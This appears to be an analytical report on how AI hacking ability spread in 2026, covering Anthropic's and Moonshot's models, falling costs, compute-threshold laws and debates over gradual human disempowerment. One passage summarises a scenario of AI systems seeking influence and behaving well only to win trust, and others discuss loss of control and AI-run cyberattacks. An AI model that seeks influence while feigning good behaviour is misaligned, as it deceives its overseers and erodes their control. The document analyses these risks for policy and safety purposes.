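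Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher outside the company suggested a different cause. He suspected that Anthropic had, for the first time, made attacks and defence a serious part of the model's reinforcement learning. Security suits this method well because a program can easily check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic could also have turned the environments it already used for safety testing into training tasks. The researcher noted that the model improved much more in security than in most other subjects, as usually happens with targeted training. But he had no inside information and called his account highly speculative.

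The best way to decide between these explanations would be to train the same model twice, once with security tasks and once with an equal amount of other coding work. If the skill comes from general improvement, both versions should gain it. Anthropic could also settle much of the dispute by publishing a list of its training tasks.

There is weaker evidence on both sides. AISI notes that its 4.7-month doubling time is close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's results on software tasks, as we would expect if security skill follows general coding skill. But developers trained heavily on code throughout that period, and some of that training may have involved security.

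Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, appears to support the view that strong security skills require targeted training. It scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in security, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If general ability were enough, the security gap should have been smaller. However, K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. Distillation could also explain the mismatch. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a US government adviser accuses Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs contained little security work, K3 would have had less chance to learn it.

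### Removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a partial version of the ideal experiment. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both before the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

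Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its improvement over K3. The full version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or 17%. Measured in log-odds, the gain fell by 27%.

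The remaining gain should not be credited entirely to general ability, because Moonshot may not have found all the relevant material, and K3's pre-training text probably included a good deal about security. K3 is also a poor baseline because, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model had far more post-training than K3, across hundreds of subjects. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is therefore more reliable. It shows that late-stage security training helped and that the model could do without much of it.

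The experiment also makes Anthropic's statement harder to interpret. Maier writes that nobody trained Moonshot's model to hack on purpose, yet its reinforcement learning did include security tasks. Anthropic might likewise have had such tasks in a large collection of coding problems without aiming for this result. The skill most likely came mainly from general coding ability, with some added by security training, but only Anthropic can say how much.

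Neither explanation requires a breakthrough. Anthropic says the skill was a by-product of a better model, while the other explanation is that the company applied an established method to a new set of tasks. Targeted training could still push one skill months ahead of its trend, so a forecaster can't assume that a skill will improve smoothly just because there has been no breakthrough. However, Anthropic credits part of the model's general improvement to research it has not described. If that research produced a single large idea, a breakthrough did contribute indirectly to the security skills.

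The difference between the two explanations matters more for prevention. If a dangerous skill requires targeted training, a developer can choose not to do that training. If general coding ability is enough, any developer that builds a good programming model will also produce much of the skill, whether or not it intends to.

### Restricted release and open models

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model and up to $100 million in usage credits to companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By June, the initial group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. In October, the company set up three levels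 of access to its strongest models for security professionals.

The head start was short. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in computer-security skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

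Moonshot's cuts therefore did not prevent the public from getting a model at the level of Mythos 5. Stricter cuts at one company would not have achieved much either, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### More flaws found than fixed

The number of recorded flaws rose sharply once Anthropic's partners had the model. Across 21 large organisations that Epoch AI tracked, serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to keep growing, because flaws often enter the public record some time after their discovery. Part of the rise probably came from higher spending on searching for flaws, so the rise does not measure how much the models had improved.

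More recorded flaws do not necessarily lead to more attacks. If attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, doubling the number of flaws will double the number exploited. If the flaws AI adds to the record are mainly obscure ones that attackers would ignore, the share will fall and the number of attacks may hardly change.

Repairs were much slower than discovery, at least at first. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. One reason was that Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax that review because of the volume of reports. The search had also been running for only about a month, leaving maintainers little time to respond.

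An unpatched flaw is less dangerous while only defenders know about it. Since November, attackers have been able to download a model that can find the same flaw, which weakens that protection. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run but warn that the transition could be "tumultuous". This early evidence fits a milder version of the premise that safeguards improve more slowly than models. Defenders found flaws very quickly with AI, but people still had to check the reports before maintainers could act on them.

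### Why computer security came first

Computer security fits the argument that steady improvement becomes dangerous unusually well. CSIS points out that the whole operation takes place on computers, where a model can act directly, and that developers train models heavily on code because programs can check the results. General progress in AI has largely meant progress at this kind of work.

Biology has more obstacles than computer security. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. But in a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a multi-stage task. Newer, better models might help more. Even so, someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment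 and practical skill, and a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and specialised facilities.

The security case is so far good evidence that general improvement can give a model most of a dangerous skill when the task is writing and running code. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that require physical work, because a model could become far more capable and still be unable to do the hardest part.

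## Judging harm that builds up gradually

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, anyone with the chips to run the model gained access to hacking skills that the leading closed models had reached in June, though it set no new record for those skills. Steady improvement can therefore do harm even if the best model crosses no new threshold, because rare abilities become widely available. It may also do harm without an attacker, if companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose influence over the results.

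### How quickly an ability gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths.

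The price of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when the score is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost roughly $3 to $5 after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices fall fastest when people have had the least time to prepare for what the ability makes possible.

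Nils Lehr, a reader, commented that investors allow AI companies to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. For open-weight models, whose prices should stay closer to costs, Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of only 4.6-fold a year on the same science test. Earlier estimates they cite range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

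Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate how prices changed for models of equal quality. These prices fell by 0.73 log points a year in 2025 and 2026, or roughly half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. Zhu's index is also fragile. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds as much as the fall.

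These results differ partly because Zhu's index covers models at all prices, while Roodman and Bye count only the cheapest one that reaches a fixed score. A company that always buys the newest model may never pay less. Someone who only wants last year's hacking ability will look for the cheapest model that has it, so the 13-fold rate is a better guide to how a dangerous skill spreads. Another reader pointed out that the benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries and of having a person check the work. A business has to pay for those, but a criminal who launches thousands of attacks may not care if most fail.

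### From data centres to home computers

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A copy of the original finding on the Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card under $2,500. It adds that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

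*How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models of all sizes on 17 benchmarks. It found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. If public tests understate the lag for small models to a similar degree, the real lag for models that run on a home computer is more like 11 to 22 months.

That is still much less time than it takes to pass a law. A company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and cut them off, but it can do neither when someone runs the model at home. The strongest open models are too big for a gaming graphics card, but a few data-centre chips linked together can run them.

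### Laws that count training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws set their thresholds by training compute, so the fall in the compute needed for training affects them directly, unlike the 13-fold fall in running costs.

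Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how many FLOP it would take later at two of the published rates of software progress.

| Years from now | Compute falls 3-fold a year | Compute falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 |

A developer could almost immediately train this ability without triggering California's law. Doing so without triggering the European presumption would become possible after 25 months at the slower rate, or one year at the faster rate. After five years at the slower rate, 200 H100 chips could do the training in a little over three months, at 25% utilisation. At the faster rate, one chip could do it in about seven weeks.

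The last figure is hard to believe because it would mean training a model as capable as today's leading ones with an eighth of the compute OpenAI used for ImageGPT in 2020. MIRI's upper estimate of 60-fold a year is even less plausible over five years, since one chip could then do the same training in less than ten minutes. These rates are for a few recent years, and the high ones can't hold for long.

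The triggers can fail much sooner than five years, though. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly 10^26 FLOP, which is right at California's line.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, examines a proposed international agreement that would use compute limits more strictly. It would ban training runs above a set size and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. As methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

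Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. He concludes that a pause of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well. Restrictions would also have to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no developer can yet prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

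Untracked chips would make this worse. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade records that suggest smugglers moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch shows how hard it would be to verify an agreement that depends on knowing where the chips are, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

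European and Californian lawmakers expected their compute thresholds to go out of date. The European Commission can change its threshold as methods improve, and can also single out a model below it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. One reason to raise the thresholds is that more ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP as leading runs grow. But better methods also let models gain dangerous abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower them.

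The best defence of the triggers is that they only need to identify the developers most likely to reach a new ability first, so that someone tests for it while only a few companies have it. Compute is a reasonable guide to who those developers will be, although GPT-5 shows that it isn't perfect. It is a poor guide to who will have the same ability three years later.

### Why the spread may be slower or less harmful

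The table assumes that improvements save as much compute in small runs as in large ones, but scale-dependent improvements save less in small runs. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that only about 37% of the historical gain, measured in logarithms, would have appeared without larger runs. If only that share of future savings applied to small runs, a 3-fold annual saving would become 1.5-fold, and after five years the ability would still need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European trigger. A 10-fold annual saving would become 2.3-fold, and the ability would need 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after five years.

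This probably overstates the protection. The 37% refers to runs of about 10^16 FLOP, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is large enough to keep most of the transformer's benefit. Better data may help small models more than large ones, as Patel and Han suspected after their experiments. A small developer can also distil a model that someone else paid to train.

Defenders also benefit from cheaper and better models. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of those flaws will already be fixed when attackers get a model of the same strength. If the price of a search keeps falling, small organisations that cannot afford a security team will be able to check their own software.

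However, a repair protects users only once they install it, so the defenders' head start helps most when one company can update every copy of its software overnight. It helps a hospital with old equipment much less, and cheap access brings in attackers who would bother to target a hospital.

### Handing over one decision at a time

Barnett's list also includes growing dependence on AI, which would make restraint harder because many people would lose something they rely on. Other researchers think dependence could itself be a catastrophe.

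Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals because each attempt produces a score, and machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. Christiano expects institutions to drift towards what they can measure. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police would create a false sense of security by hiding their failures.

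For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and correcting it would become a job for AI trained on some measurable target. People would still be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind others economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

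The second half of the essay describes a sudden failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as doing so earned them more trust. A war or a large cyberattack could then cause many automated systems to fail at once, when people could no longer manage without them. Quickly fixing every small failure might make this worse, because society would never experience a medium-sized failure as a warning.

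Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if developers succeed, because the problem lies in the incentives of companies and governments.

Economies and states serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so a business that ignores people has neither staff nor customers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and a government that relies on taxes from AI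 companies has less reason to listen to voters.

Harm can build up through decisions that each look reasonable. Suppose a benefits office gives AI a tenth of the cases that people still decide each year, because AI is cheaper and makes no more mistakes than they do. With these invented figures, people decide 35% of the cases after ten years and 12% after twenty. To return to the old system after ten years, the office would need to hire and train almost twice as many caseworkers as it still had. Kulveit and colleagues expect the supply of such people to run out early, since few will spend years learning a job they think AI will soon take over.

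Competition keeps the process going. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the political and cultural resistance that might have stopped them.

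Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but no longer direct the economy, and a worse one, in which AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. They think the worse outcome could end in extinction. The early steps of the argument are easier to accept than the last, because even a weakened electorate could vote to tax AI companies long before people went hungry. The argument works only if people lose political power before they lose their incomes, or at about the same time.

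### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. Calling it "normal" doesn't imply that it is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

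After someone invents a better method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. That last stage is slow even when the invention is quick. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and jobs to suit the motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. They also note that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but by one estimate its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

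Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that an AI system, however capable, has power to change the world only if people give it access, money and authority. People can refuse any of these, and can limit, monitor and audit what they do allow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. They also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with every task. They predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, which depend too much on chance, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

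On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences outside the model, in spam filters, secure software and controls on dangerous materials. Like Barnett, they expect capable models to become cheap and widespread, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that effort should go into making society harder to damage rather than restricting who may have a model. They argue that such restrictions fail as soon as a model leaks, and leave everyone dependent on a few companies in the meantime.

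The argument that adoption will be slow is a strong reply to forecasts of sudden upheaval, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a mechanism that could take decades. Slow adoption gives people time to notice a problem, but it also makes each handover to AI easier to accept. The disagreement is about whether institutions will correct themselves when they notice that something is wrong.

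In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people will at least fight back against losing control to AI. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked organised resistance and political conflict. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control could therefore change AI's course well before anyone loses it.

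The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that competition would eventually replace those who resist. But they mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it. Local opposition has already stopped data-centre projects, though it is unclear whether resistance can also slow the handover of decisions. Jedlička's alternative is not reassuring either, since he thinks the conflict might be more disruptive than the technology.

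Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their differences with another group of critics. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do roughly all the mental work that people do, and that a system that could do so in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems and that its spread through the economy is generally good. Kulveit and colleagues fear the consequences of that spread, so the agreement mostly does not address their argument.

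### What the 2026 data can test

Counting users is a weak test of dependence, because people can rely on a calculator every day without losing control of anything. Better evidence would be a rising share of decisions that no person reviews, or organisations trying and failing to stop using AI. A lasting fall in workers' share of national income would directly support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since that share has stayed close to 60% for over a century. If organisations regularly withdrew bad AI systems and carried on without them, that would be evidence against it.

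The adoption figures for 2026 support both sides in part. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so individuals are not adopting it slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue was about $105 billion, which is very large for such young companies but only about a thousandth of world output. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between people trying a product and an economy reorganising around it.

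The supply of chips may not hold back that reorganisation for long. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents at once. By that estimate, if every chip ran agents nonstop, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees, equivalent to 4% to 20% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on whether organisations will want that many agents, which is still an open question. These figures don't measure who makes the final decisions.

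Data on attacks are a better test of cheap access. AI Hacking Incidents, a public database, collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At its current pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The type of attack has changed more than the total. AI did part of the work itself in 16% of the attacks reported in 2025 and 45% of those reported in 2026. In the others it only assisted a person, for example by faking a voice. But these figures include only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and interest in the subject grew a great deal over the period. Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers.

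Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, since better models do not automatically produce more successful attacks. However, the polls were only three months apart, and a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies. Both polls also came before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so they can't show what happens once anyone can download a model that strong.
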